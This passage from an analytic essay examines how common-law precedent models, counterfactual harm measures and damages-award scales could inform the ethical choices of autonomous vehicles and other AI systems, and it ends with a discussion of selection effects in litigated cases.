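- **L2, for liability:** that person was likely to die.
- **N1, against liability:** the manoeuvre spared someone serious injury.
- **N2, against liability:** the driver had under a second to react.

A court faces a case with L1, N1 and N2. It finds no liability, and gives N1 as its reason. That decision has the following effect on later cases:

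| Factors in the new case | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| L1, N1, N2 | No liability | No liability |
| L1, N1 | Open | No liability |
| L1, N2 | Open | Open |
| L1, L2, N1 | Open | Open |

In the second row, the driver had more time. Under the reason model this makes no difference, because the first court did not rely on the shortage of time. A later court that found the driver liable would have to hold that L1 outweighs N1, and the first court held the opposite. Under the result model, the first court established only that N1 and N2 together outweigh L1, so a later court may distinguish its decision.

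In the last row, the person hit was likely to die, and nobody has yet decided whether N1 outweighs L1 and L2 together. The court can rule for or against the driver, but the precedent limits the reasons it can give. It may find the driver liable because of L2, or because of L1 and L2 together, but not because of L1 alone.

Suppose the second court finds liability because of L2. Four factors give 16 possible combinations. Under the reason model, the first decision settles four of them and the second settles another four. A case with all four factors is still open, because neither court has decided whether L2 outweighs N1 and N2 together. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty argues that courts in effect build a shared ranking of reasons case by case, and that this describes their work better than the idea that they write and amend rules.

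Each case constrains more later decisions under the reason model, but somebody has to identify the judge's reason. Bench-Capon discusses *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), a dispute over the recipe for the drink Lynchburg Lemonade. Mason had kept the recipe secure and his product was unique, but others could easily copy it. The court held that ease of copying did not prevent the recipe from being a trade secret. Its discussion of the point did not mention uniqueness, so Bench-Capon infers that the security measures were enough. Under the result model, a later defendant could distinguish *Mason* simply because the new product was not unique. Because judges rarely label the ratio of a decision, a programmer using the reason model would have to make many such inferences.

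### The cyclist in the swerve example

If the swerve example has no barrier, swerving right endangers a previously safe cyclist (L1) to spare a pedestrian a catastrophic injury (N1). It is harder to say whether L2 is present, because the court never set a threshold for "likely". The cyclist has a 20% chance of dying, which most people would not call likely. If L2 is absent, the invented precedent forces a finding of no liability under the reason model. If the programmer treats any risk above 10% as "likely", L2 is present and the case is open.

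The court was also looking back at a person the driver had already hit, whereas the car has to classify someone it may still miss. If a collision would almost certainly kill the cyclist, a judge might find afterwards that L2 was present, even though the risk before the swerve was only 20%.

With the barrier put back, the driver had a less harmful way out, a fact the four factors do not cover. *Bailey* suggests that this should count towards liability. If the programmer adds it as a fifth factor, the case has a new factor on the losing side, so its outcome is open however "likely" is defined.

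A finding of no liability for swerving also doesn't mean that a car should swerve. A car choosing between three actions would have to treat each as a separate case, and if more than one led to no liability, it would need another rule to choose between them.

### Proposals for using these methods in machines

In 2016 Bart Verheij, a Dutch researcher in AI and law, used earlier work on how courts balance social values to propose a logic for ethical decisions. One case in that earlier work is *Young v Hitchens* (1844), in which a fisherman was closing his net around some fish when a rival entered through the gap and caught them. The court had to weigh the fisherman's livelihood against free competition, and found for the rival.

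Verheij represents possible situations, each including what the agent does, and ranks them from better to worse. A conclusion follows provisionally from some facts if it holds in at least one of the best-ranked situations that fit them. Suppose the best situation with a pedestrian ahead is one in which the road behind is clear and the car brakes hard. From "there is a pedestrian ahead", the program may conclude that the car should brake hard. If the facts also include a motorcyclist close behind, the program considers only situations with the motorcyclist, and the best of those may be one in which the car brakes gently. The ranking can come from numbers, such as probabilities and values, but doesn't have to, which avoids Goodall's problem of giving every injury a number. Somebody still has to supply the ranking, though. Verheij developed the theory but did not test it in a vehicle.

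Ilaria Canavotto and Horty point out that engineers who write a machine's norms by hand have to foresee every exception, while nobody can be sure what norms a machine has learned from data. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto 2023) describes a hybrid in which norms accumulate as they do in the common law. Different people can decide individual cases and give their reasons, and the reason model determines what each decision requires in later cases.

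She suggests a robot childminder as an application. A household example from Horty's work shows how it might learn. Jo lets Emma stay up to watch television because she is nine, although she hasn't finished her dinner. The next day Jack doesn't let Max, who is twelve, stay up because he hasn't done his homework. Emma had done hers, so the two decisions are consistent. A robot that stored both could let another nine-year-old stay up if she had finished her homework but not her dinner. *The Logic of Precedent* (Horty, 2025) develops the account of common-law reasoning behind this approach.

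*Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), a report on a research seminar, also describes the childminder as a possible application. Neither account reports a working robot. A robot childminder would be an easier place to start than a car, because it could usually ask a parent about an open case.

Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis now lead a successor project, running from December 2024 to November 2028. The Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF) is supporting it with €594,956, according to the fund's *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems*. The team plans to combine large language models with logic and legal reasoning, both to translate long codes into symbols that a program can use and to derive complex norms from simple decisions. WWTF's German summary gives road traffic codes as an example. Those codes are legislation, so the part of the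 project closest to driving involves translating written rules rather than learning from cases.

*Case Repositories* applies a related idea to chatbots, though its cases get their authority from experts and the public and not from courts. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed collecting difficult questions that people might ask an AI system, together with judgements about which answers are appropriate. They demonstrated the process with legal advice:

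1. They collected 33 initial cases, many from an online forum where people ask for legal advice.
2. They held six workshops with 20 legal experts, who identified the details that affected which response was appropriate. For a question about a mobile game company, these included where the company operated and whether children played its games.
3. They used the language model GPT-4 to write variations of the cases by changing one of these details at a time.
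4. They designed a task in which members of the public rate five kinds of response, from a refusal to a specific answer, on scales from 1 to 5 for appropriateness and possible harm.

Feng and colleagues had not yet settled how many public judgements would be enough, and they did not test whether a chatbot gave better answers with the repository. Their third step could be useful for cars, because changing one fact at a time would show which facts people think are relevant. The public's task is less suitable for the reason model, since it collects scores without asking people for their reasons. Feng and colleagues also suggest that a case may be a weak precedent if people take no firm position on it. That is sensible for most questions to a chatbot, but people often hesitate over choices between injuries.

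### Who chooses the factors?

In all of these systems, somebody decides which facts the machine may consider. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit) describes an earlier system, GenEth, in which experts chose the ethically relevant features of a domain and then decided a set of dilemmas. The program derived general principles from their answers. Feng and colleagues' workshops also rely on experts, but let them question one another's choices. Neither method guarantees that a court would choose the same features.

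Blass (2018), in *Legal, Ethical, Customizable Artificial Intelligence*, hoped to reduce this dependence by having software find the principles itself. His program compares the relationships between people and events in several examples, keeps what they share, and applies the result to new cases. He suspected that legal language was too complex for the software of the time, and planned to have experts translate judgements by hand where necessary. Language models have since made this complexity much less of an obstacle. A program must still decide which facts in a judgement mattered, and Blass proposed a good way to test whether it has done so correctly. The program would infer a rule from a series of precedents, and he would compare that rule with the one judges applied in the next real case. None of the proposals for machines described above includes results from such a test on road accidents.

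Even a well-chosen factor may not always favour the same side. N2 might count towards liability if the car had so little time because it was following too closely. Alcaraz and colleagues deal with this by adding facts that strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason. For example, "the car caused the emergency" could cancel N2. This works well when the designers foresee the exception, but the problem with writing norms by hand was that designers had to foresee every exception.

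Researchers also disagree about how much structure the factors need. "The person hit had been in no danger" is a conclusion that a court might draw from the cyclist's lane, speed and distance from the car. Bench-Capon argues that such intermediate factors play no part in how precedents constrain later courts, while Canavotto and Horty defend a role for them in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*. This matters for a car because its sensors detect lanes and distances, and somebody has to decide whether an earlier ruling about "danger" also determines which lanes and distances count as dangerous.

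### When the decisions conflict

Horty's basic test assumes that the stored decisions are consistent. If two of them contradict each other, adding another can't make the record consistent, so every possible outcome fails the test. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* generalises the reason model to remove this assumption and shows that the new version still gives sensible results. Canavotto returned to the subject in 2025.

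Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, instead add the court and the date to each case, so that a program can tell which decisions still bind. They use a simplified version of the courts of England and Wales. In their example, a High Court judge finds three relevant precedents. Two favour the plaintiff, one from the Supreme Court and one from the Court of Appeal. The third, also from the Court of Appeal, favours the defendant. A simple count would favour the plaintiff.

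But the Supreme Court later overruled its own decision, and the Court of Appeal's decision for the plaintiff went against that later ruling. A decision is *per incuriam* if the court made it unaware of a binding precedent. Under Di Florio and colleagues' approach, neither of the plaintiff's cases binds the judge, so the defendant wins. Where valid precedents still conflict, the researchers choose between them by the rank of the courts and the dates of the decisions, and they work out when this gives a single answer.

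This is a considerable improvement on counting cases, and a machine could apply it reliably if its records were accurate. But it assumes one hierarchy with a single court at the top, so a car in the United States would need a separate set of precedents for each state. Manufacturers would also have to update the car's records whenever a court overruled a decision.

### Cases that no precedent settles

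A precedent may still be informative about an open case. Capps (2026), in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*, argues that to respect a precedent, a judge must accept its holding (the point of law it decides) and also update her other beliefs on the assumption that the holding is true. He explains this with Bayesian epistemology, which treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them when new information arrives.

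To see how this might work, suppose a judge is considering three views of the law before the invented precedent:

| View | Before the precedent | After the precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A driver may never move a danger onto an uninvolved person | 50% | 0% |
| A driver may do so to spare someone serious injury | 20% | 40% |
| A driver may do so only if the new victim is unlikely to die | 30% | 60% |

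The precedent rules out the first view and leaves the relative probabilities of the other two unchanged. In the undecided case, where the person hit was likely to die, only the second view lets the driver escape liability. The precedent raises the probability of that result from 20% to 40% but does not settle the case. This seems a fair account of how lawyers use analogies, but it is less useful to a programmer because the answer depends on the starting probabilities. A judge who began with 40% for the second view and 10% for the third would put the probability of the same result at 80%.

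Alcaraz and colleagues would fill the gaps by giving each reason a numerical weight. In initial experiments, they have estimated the weights with a genetic algorithm, which generates many possible solutions and repeatedly improves the ones that best match the known outcomes. But several sets of weights can fit the same decisions. In the simplest version, the program adds up the weights on each side. If L1 weighs 2, N1 weighs 4 and N2 weighs 1, the weights fit the invented precedent, because the factors against liability win by 5 to 2. If L2 weighs 3, the driver in the open case is liable by 5 to 4. If L2 weighs 1, he isn't, by 4 to 3. Both sets of weights fit the precedent, so the program would need more cases to choose between them.

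When past cases don't settle a dilemma, a car can fall back on a fixed rule such as braking in its lane, whereas a judge must still decide the case. The car should probably not store its own choice as a new precedent, since it has no authority to make law. The fallback might have to cover most serious dilemmas, though, because courts have rarely ruled on harming one person to spare another.

### Reading the factors in time

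The University of Hamburg's *Project Idea* sets three conditions for machines that reason in ways taken from law. They must be able to reason in real time and explain their behaviour by reference to rules, and people must be able to check that behaviour in advance. Factor-based methods suit all three conditions well once the machine knows which factors are present. A computer can compare two short lists of factors almost instantly, and the program can name the precedent it followed.

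A manufacturer could also work out the result for every combination of factors before selling the car, since even 26 factors, as in CATO, give only about 67 million combinations. Liu and colleagues prove that a set of precedents is consistent exactly when some classifier, a program that sorts situations into outcomes, can reproduce all of it while obeying one condition. Adding factors for the winning side, or removing factors for the losing side, must never change the outcome. An engineer could look for violations of this condition in software that had learned from data. A program would violate it, for example, by excusing a swerve that was likely to kill a cyclist but not an otherwise identical swerve that was unlikely to.

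Recognising the factors is much harder. According to *Normative Autonomous Vehicles*, the outline of a research workshop, a car has to apply vague legal concepts while modelling physical objects such as long trucks and predicting what other road users intend. Its sensors produce probabilities, but the basic models require a yes or no for each factor. The sensors might give a 70% probability that the shape beside the car is a cyclist, and only a rough estimate of how badly a collision would injure him.

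Some of this uncertainty doesn't affect the result. In the invented example, a program using the reason model doesn't need information about N2, because a case with L1 and N1 has the same result whether or not N2 is present. But it needs information about L2, because the precedent settles the case only if the cyclist is unlikely to die.

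## Can damages awards supply a scale of harm?

A scale of harm works better with uncertain sensor data than a list of factors does. In Goodall's formula, a 20% chance of killing a cyclist counts as a fifth of a death, so nobody has to decide whether the cyclist is "likely" to die. But the formula requires a number for the severity of each injury, and courts produce such numbers whenever they award damages.

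Nobody appears to have published a method that ranks the harms a robot might do by what courts have awarded for them. Kraus and colleagues come closest, because they would allow court payments in their table of losses, but the figures in their example come from the National Safety Council. The method below combines an existing definition of harm with the law of damages, a standard regression and Goodall's formula.

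### Defining harm before measuring it

A court awarding damages tries to put the injured person in the position she would have been in if the defendant had not wronged her, as far as money can do that. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned a similar comparison into a formula. They start from a common philosophical definition, under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Because "without it" is vague, they compare the action with a stated default, such as giving a placebo or following ordinary clinical practice. If the agent takes action a and the outcome is y, the harm is

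h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) · max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

Here y* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and P(y* | a, y) is the probability that it would have done so, given what actually happened. U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The formula counts only cases in which the default would have been better, so a chance of benefit does not cancel a chance of harm.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so a scale that counted only deaths would rate them equally. If the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients who would have lived without it.

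Richens and colleagues then subtract a penalty from the ordinary measure of how good an outcome is:

V = U − λh

A larger λ makes the agent more reluctant to cause harm. Richens and colleagues' formula covers one person, but we can easily add up benefits and harms over several. If braking is the default in the swerve example, swerving right benefits the pedestrian and harms the cyclist, and the car should swerve only if the benefit exceeds (1 + λ) times the harm. This is the stricter version of the minimal-harm rule from the necessity cases, with k equal to 1 + λ. Richens and colleagues leave λ for the user to choose, so they explain what k does but don't give a value for it.

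Under this definition, the default action can never harm anyone. A car that brakes in its lane and paralyses the pedestrian has done no harm, because braking was the default. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug, the obvious default, harms the patient if the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction to it. They replace the default action with a default utility, which is a baseline level of wellbeing for the person affected. An action then harms someone if it leaves her below that baseline and if taking it instead of some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one.

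Beckers and colleagues' main example is a car that detects a stationary vehicle on a highway. The driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, but the crash is 8 seconds away, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. They give Bob a utility of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary vehicle. If the default utility is 1, the car harmed him. Their test for causation lets them change some facts while holding others fixed, in this case that the car did not hit the stationary vehicle. If the car had not steered into the fence either, Bob would have been unhurt.

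The manufacturer can reply that Bob would actually have been worse off without the fence. Beckers and colleagues reserve the term "strict harm" for cases where that reply fails. Bob believes he could have swerved round the vehicle if the car had warned him. If he is right, and a warning was one of the car's options, the car strictly harmed him. Bob and the manufacturer disagree about what else the car could have done, and a court would ask the same question in a claim over a defective design.

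*Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three researchers, measures the amount of harm. Let u be the utility of what happened, u′ the utility of the alternative outcome and d the default. The harm is

max{0, min(d, u′) − u}

for whichever alternative gives the largest figure. Steering into the fence therefore does Bob a harm of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But if the car does nothing and hits the vehicle, the best alternative outcome is the fence, and the harm is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 as well. A car that minimised this quantity would have no preference between a mild injury and a severe one. If the fence left Bob at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the two harms would be 0.7 and 0.3, and the car would choose the worse crash. Counting only strict harm repairs this, because the fence then scores zero. Beckers and colleagues leave strict harm out of the quantitative account on the ground that the distinction rarely matters, but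 it matters a great deal to a car choosing between two crashes.

A simpler fix is to measure every outcome from the same baseline, an uninjured person. The fence then scores 0.5 and the stationary vehicle scores 1, whatever the alternatives were. The term s(x) in Goodall's formula works this way, and courts do roughly the same when they work out compensation.

Adding harms together requires further choices. Beckers and colleagues describe a driverless car that has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on each trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. Minimising expected harm favours the slower speed, but they suppose that buyers who know the figures still prefer the faster one. Treating very small probabilities as zero can match that preference. A manufacturer should not program this rule, even though it may describe buyers accurately, because over 10 million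 trips the faster speed would kill about ten people and the slower speed about five. A more useful suggestion is to add a penalty whenever the average harm to an identifiable group exceeds the general average by a set amount, which could stop a fleet from steadily shifting danger onto cyclists.

### What an award pays for

The American law review article *Revenge Against Robots* explains that a pedestrian who wins a claim against a driver may recover medical bills, lost wages and an approximate sum for pain and suffering. Only the sum for pain and suffering is meant to reflect how bad the injury is to live with. The rest covers financial consequences, which after a catastrophic injury can include decades of nursing care, equipment and adapted housing.

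In England and Wales, judges use the Judicial College Guidelines to keep awards for pain and suffering fairly consistent. The book sorts past awards by type of injury and gives a bracket for each. In the 2024 edition, the bracket for tetraplegia, paralysis affecting all four limbs, runs from about £396,000 to £493,000. The judge chooses a figure based on factors such as the claimant's age, pain and remaining independence. The brackets are not binding, but lawyers also use them to settle many claims before trial.

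A programmer could skip the statistics and take severity ratios from these brackets. The ratios would then exclude the cost of nursing care, which is a poor guide to how much somebody suffers. But the Guidelines have no bracket for the loss of life. Their chapter on fatal injuries covers only what the victim went through before dying.

Parliament has standardised some awards more strictly. Since 2021, a fixed tariff has applied to most whiplash injuries suffered in cars, at well below the sums that courts used to award. The tariff does not apply to cyclists, motorcyclists or pedestrians. A car passenger can therefore receive less than a cyclist for the same neck injury, because of a policy to reduce insurance claims. A researcher who ignored this would produce a scale that gives the passenger's injury less weight.

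### Estimating severity from the awards

Suppose that a researcher has collected a large number of awards and adjusted them for inflation. Let A be the award in one case, j the type of injury and Z a set of other facts about the case, such as the claimant's age and earnings, the court and the year. She could fit this regression:

ln A = α + β_j + γ·Z + e

The coefficient β_j measures how much injury j raises or lowers the award once the other facts are taken into account, and e is whatever the equation does not explain. The logarithm is useful because a few awards are enormous, and because facts such as age tend to change an award by a percentage rather than a fixed sum. The severity of injury j is then the average award that the equation predicts for it:

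s(j) = c_j · exp(α + β_j + γ·z)

Here z is one set of facts the researcher uses for everybody, and c_j turns the typical award for that injury into the mean award. If e is normally distributed with standard deviation σ_j, then c_j = exp(σ_j²/2). This correction can change the ratios. If σ is 1 for catastrophic injuries and 0.5 for deaths, it raises the figure for catastrophic injuries by 65% and the figure for deaths by 13%.

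The decision step is Goodall's formula with awards in place of severities. The car takes the option X with the smallest expected award:

Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Only the ratios between awards affect the choice. A court system that was twice as generous to everyone would produce the same driving.

The researcher would have to clean the data before fitting anything. If a pedestrian was half to blame and received 1.5 million, the harm to her was 3 million, so the researcher should restore the deduction. Otherwise the car would behave like Casey's liability-minimising firm, which gives less weight to a pedestrian's injuries if she was careless. The researcher would also have to remove punitive damages, which do not measure the injury, although *Crashing into the Unknown* calls them an overriding concern for anyone facing a tort claim. Failed claims should not be recorded as zero harm, because someone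 may still have been hurt, but leaving them out creates a sampling problem.

Earnings are harder to deal with. A surgeon's broken hand attracts a larger award than a retired person's, so a car that used the full prediction would steer towards the retired person. *Response*, a 2018 reply to a commentary on a virtual-reality driving study, suggests a way to avoid this. The study's researchers had fitted a regression to people's choices between potential victims, and noted that a developer could change its parameters, or exclude a factor, to comply with the law. A researcher working with awards should keep earnings in the regression but use the same earnings for every victim when calculating s(j). Dropping earnings before fitting would make injuries that happen mostly to well-paid people look more severe than they are. Because the courts did not make this adjustment, the resulting scale includes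 a moral decision by the developer.

Awards may also reflect who caused the injury. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, by Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, found that trial judges treated identical injuries as more serious when a self-driving vehicle had caused them. This bias would affect the car's choices only if it raised awards for some injuries by a larger percentage than for others. Awards for injuries caused by human drivers avoid the problem and, for now, there are far more of them.

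### The swerve example with awards

Suppose that the regression gives 3 million for a catastrophic injury, 1 million for a death and 0.3 million for a moderate injury. These figures are invented, and so is the following breakdown, which shows how such totals could arise:

| Component (millions) | Catastrophic injury | Death | Moderate injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care and treatment | 2.0 | 0 | 0.05 |
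| Lost earnings, or lost support for dependants | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.2 |
| Pain and suffering, or bereavement | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Funeral | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Braking has an expected award of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 million, swerving right towards the cyclist 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 million, and swerving left into the barrier 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 million. The car therefore endangers the cyclist, even though it could have spared both him and the pedestrian by moderately injuring its passenger.

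The result depends on the low figure for a death. If a death counted for more than 1.35 million, the barrier would be the cheapest option and the car would select it. At 10 million, the cyclist option would cost 2 million, far more than the barrier.

The award for a death is low because the person who suffered the loss is no longer there to compensate, not because courts believe death is a third as bad as paralysis. A paralysed pedestrian's award also has to cover care for the rest of her life. English law awards nothing for the loss of life itself. Under the Fatal Accidents Act 1976, dependants can claim the financial support they have lost, and certain close relatives receive a fixed bereavement sum, which was £15,120 for deaths from May 2020. These are mainly the spouse, civil partner or long-term cohabitant of the person who died, or the parents of a child under 18.

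If the cyclist is a single adult whom nobody depends on, no one can claim either the lost support or the bereavement sum. Only the funeral remains in the invented breakdown, so his death costs 10,000 and a 20% chance of it costs 2,000. A car with that information would hit him to avoid almost any other harm. Using one average figure for all deaths avoids this extreme, but the average is still low for the same reason.

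Goodall proposed that any scale should start from rules that nearly everyone accepts: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and vulnerable road users come first. These awards break the first rule by valuing a catastrophic injury above a death. A developer could correct this by raising the value of a death to at least that of a catastrophic injury. With both at 3 million, the cyclist option costs 0.6 million, so the car hits the barrier. The correction is sensible, but the developer, not a court, would then be setting the most important number on the scale.

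### The value of a statistical life

Governments use a different figure, the value of a statistical life, when they decide whether a safer road is worth its cost. It is the total that a large group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, the group would pay $10 million and could expect to save one life. The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023. The British government's figure for a road death is much lower, at roughly £2 million, but still more than a hundred times the bereavement sum.

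This figure corrects the main fault in the awards, because it counts what people would give up to stay alive. It also makes it tempting to take the awards for injuries and simply replace the award for death, as the 10 million figure did. The trouble is that the two kinds of number measure different things. The US department has its own scale for injuries, which values a moderate injury at 4.7% of a death and a critical injury, the highest grade that people can survive, at 59.3%. If a death is worth 10 million and the catastrophic injury in the swerve example counts as critical, the three sets of values give these expected costs:

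| Option (millions) | Awards only | Awards, with death at 10 | US official ratios, with death at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.56 |
| Swerve right, towards the cyclist | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Swerve left, into the barrier | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

Hitting the barrier is the least harmful option under both scales that use the higher value for a death. Without the barrier, the two scales give different results. Under the mixed scale the car stays in its lane, because the harm is 1.8 there and 2.0 if it steers towards the cyclist. Under the official ratios it steers towards the cyclist, because the harm of staying in lane rises to 3.56. The mixed scale protects the cyclist only because it values his life by what people would pay and the pedestrian's injury by what a court would award. That mismatch is not a moral argument for staying in lane. A developer has to value all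 the outcomes in the same way, and a consistent official scale protects an uninvolved person no more than the awards do, so the rule still needs the multiplier k to provide that protection.

The statistical value of a life is also limited because it comes from what people say or do when they face very small risks. Most of them would want far more than a proportionate sum to accept a 20% chance of being killed. Choosing a dollar value for a life does not settle whether the relevant risk is that 20% or the tiny one each road user faces when the programmer writes the rule, which is the question von Ungern-Sternberg's vaccination example raised.

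### The weights in published planners

Engineers who build planning software have mostly found their severity scales elsewhere. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) describes a steering controller that always takes the path with the lowest injury severity, which is treated as the least harm to society. Simulations done beforehand provide the controller with figures for how far the car would crumple against a rigid barrier, or how fast it would be travelling when it hit a pedestrian. Engineers can measure both quantities well, but the units differ, so somebody has to decide how much crumpling is as bad as a given speed of impact. The ratio of damages awards would otherwise supply that comparison.

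Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm, much as Goodall did. Their planner adds up the risks to the car and to everyone else for each possible path, then combines the total with the ordinary costs of driving. They compared it with an earlier planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios:

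| | Earlier planner | Wei and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 70.70% | 77.95% |
| Total harm | 22.35 | 18.16 |
| Harm to the automated car | 11.50 | 9.86 |
| Harm to all other road users | 10.84 | 8.30 |
| Harm to vulnerable road users | 3.11 | 3.45 |

Total harm fell by 19%, but harm to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, rose by 11%. The row for all other road users appears to include them, since it and the row for the car add up to the total. If so, harm to the remaining road users fell from 7.73 to 4.85, or by 37%. Most of the improvement went to people in vehicles. Wei and Wang suggest that the planner may have given too much weight to total harm. They do not publish the weight, and they also changed the software that predicts movement, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Still, the rise in harm to vulnerable road users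 is a good reason to include a penalty for harm to an identifiable group.

Other researchers' scales differ more than their formulas do. When Mbrice and colleagues labelled their scenarios in 2026, they counted injured pedestrians, so a bruise and a death had equal weight. Kraus and colleagues used National Safety Council figures, in which a death costs 11.5 times as much as a serious injury. On those figures, if there were no barrier and the pedestrian's catastrophic injury counted as "serious", braking would cost $97,200 and swerving right $373,800. The car would therefore stay in its lane, whereas under the US official ratios it would steer towards the cyclist. The two scales disagree mainly because "serious" covers many injuries far milder than paralysis. A regression on awards would have the same weakness if the researcher used broad types of injury.

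Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, instead give road users different moral claims on the car's behaviour. They developed this approach in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), which aims for a "minimally-harming machine" that does no moral reasoning of its own. Experts decide in advance which facts about a person strengthen a claim to safety. They might decide, for example, that a child on foot always has priority over a passenger, or that priority always goes to the most vulnerable person. The designers can then choose between several rules for settling conflicting claims, according to what the public expects. In such a scheme, awards could help to measure how badly each person might be hurt, while the claims would determine who has priority. A cyclist who was safe until the car turned might well have the strongest claim, but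 the damages awarded for his death could not reflect that.

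## Is the record of past cases a sound sample for machines?

Anyone who estimates a scale of harm from awards, or trains a program on decided cases, assumes that the record is a fair sample of the situations a machine will meet. But the record consists of disputes that people chose to bring and then failed to settle, and nearly all the drivers in them were human. This matters most when a developer takes averages or frequencies from the record, because an unrepresentative sample can make them misleading. A developer who works from doctrine needs a correct reading more than a representative sample, since a doctrine can bind later courts even if it comes from one strange case.

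### Which disputes reach a judge

The most basic assumption is that, among cases with the same recorded facts, the ones that reach judgement are no different from the ones that don't. When this assumption fails, the result is a selection effect, a distortion caused by observing a non-random sample of cases.

Cases drop out of the record at several points. Some injured people never sue, and Eisenberg and Farber, in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, treat this as a separate selection process. They assume that individuals vary more than companies in how readily they go to court, and use data on more than 200,000 federal civil cases to examine how this difference affects trial rates and results.

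Most people who do sue end up settling. Since 1957, New York courts have required lawyers who work for a share of the winnings to file a statement of what each case settled for and what it cost. Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017), in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, used these statements for 2004 to 2013 and found that 84% of cases in the state courts settled. The figure is more than a decade old and was much higher than those in earlier studies, so it is not a reliable estimate of the current national rate. But a researcher who read only the judgements from those courts would have missed about five cases in six.

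This would do little harm if cases settled at random. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that they don't. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), set out the model step by step. Imagine every accident as a point on a line, further to the right the less careful the defendant was. The legal standard is also a point on the line, and the defendant loses if the accident lies on it or to its right. Both sides know where the standard is. Each estimates the position of the accident with a random error, and uses that estimate to work out the chance that the plaintiff will win. Let P_p be the plaintiff's figure for that chance and P_d the defendant's. The case goes to trial if

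P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

Here C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the damages at stake. They go to trial only if the plaintiff rates its own chance of winning higher than the defendant does, by enough to outweigh the money they would save by settling.

Suppose $1 million is at stake and a trial would cost $150,000 more than a settlement. The parties will then go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning exceeds the defendant's by more than 15 percentage points. If the plaintiff thinks the accident lies exactly on the legal standard, she puts her chance at 50%. A defendant who places the accident one standard deviation further in his own favour puts her chance at 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. Now suppose the plaintiff places the accident two standard deviations from the standard in the defendant's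 favour, and the defendant places it three. They disagree about the facts as much as before, but they put her chance at about 2% and 0.1%, so they settle. Trials therefore cluster around the legal standard, where either side could win.

### How the model has fared

Klerman and Lee identify five predictions in the original article and review the evidence for each:

| Prediction | How it has fared |
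|---|---|
| Tried cases are not a random sample of disputes | Well supported, and also true under rival models |
| Plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50% as both sides predict results more accurately | Modest support, and most rival models do not predict it |
| Plaintiffs' win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute were tried | Modest support, and hard to test because nobody knows who would have won the settled cases |
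| Plaintiffs win less than half of trials if the defendant has more at stake, and more than half if they do | Partly confirmed |
| Win rates at trial reveal nothing about the law | Probably false |

Individual tests have similarly mixed results. *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* compares trial rates with win rates across case types and across judges, and reports strong evidence for the model. In Siegelman and Waldfogel's *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* (1999), the model fitted four of six case types. Chang and Hubbard, in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, describe the support from earlier work as qualified.

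Patent cases show how large the distortion can be. *The Selection Effects (and Lack Thereof) in Patent Litigation* estimates that, without selection, patent holders would win 75% to 85% of disputes over whether a patent is valid. They won less than 60% of the ones that courts decided. The study found no substantial bias on whether somebody had infringed the patent. Because selection can distort results on one legal question and barely affect another, a researcher working on road accidents would have to check liability and damages separately.

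The best evidence against a large selection effect concerns damages. In the New York data, Helland and colleagues found that settled and litigated cases had almost exactly the same average recovery. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018) offers a model with no selection bias that fits the same kind of data, although generalised versions of the models with selection also fit it. These findings are encouraging for anyone building a scale from awards, but they are not enough, because the two groups of cases can have the same average recovery and still involve different mixtures of injuries, and the data leave out people who never hired a lawyer.

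Researchers also disagree about whether win rates can reveal changes in the law. In *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, Klerman and Lee (2014) argued that win rates sometimes can, because selection is only partial. Gelbach (2016) called that view "unduly optimistic".

The prediction about unequal stakes deserves more attention from developers than the 50% prediction. A company with thousands of identical cars on the road has more to lose from a judgement than one injured person has to gain, so it has reason to pay generously to settle the cases it expects to lose. If manufacturers then won most of the cases that went to trial, this would be weak evidence that their software drove carefully.

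### A record that exaggerates bad swerves

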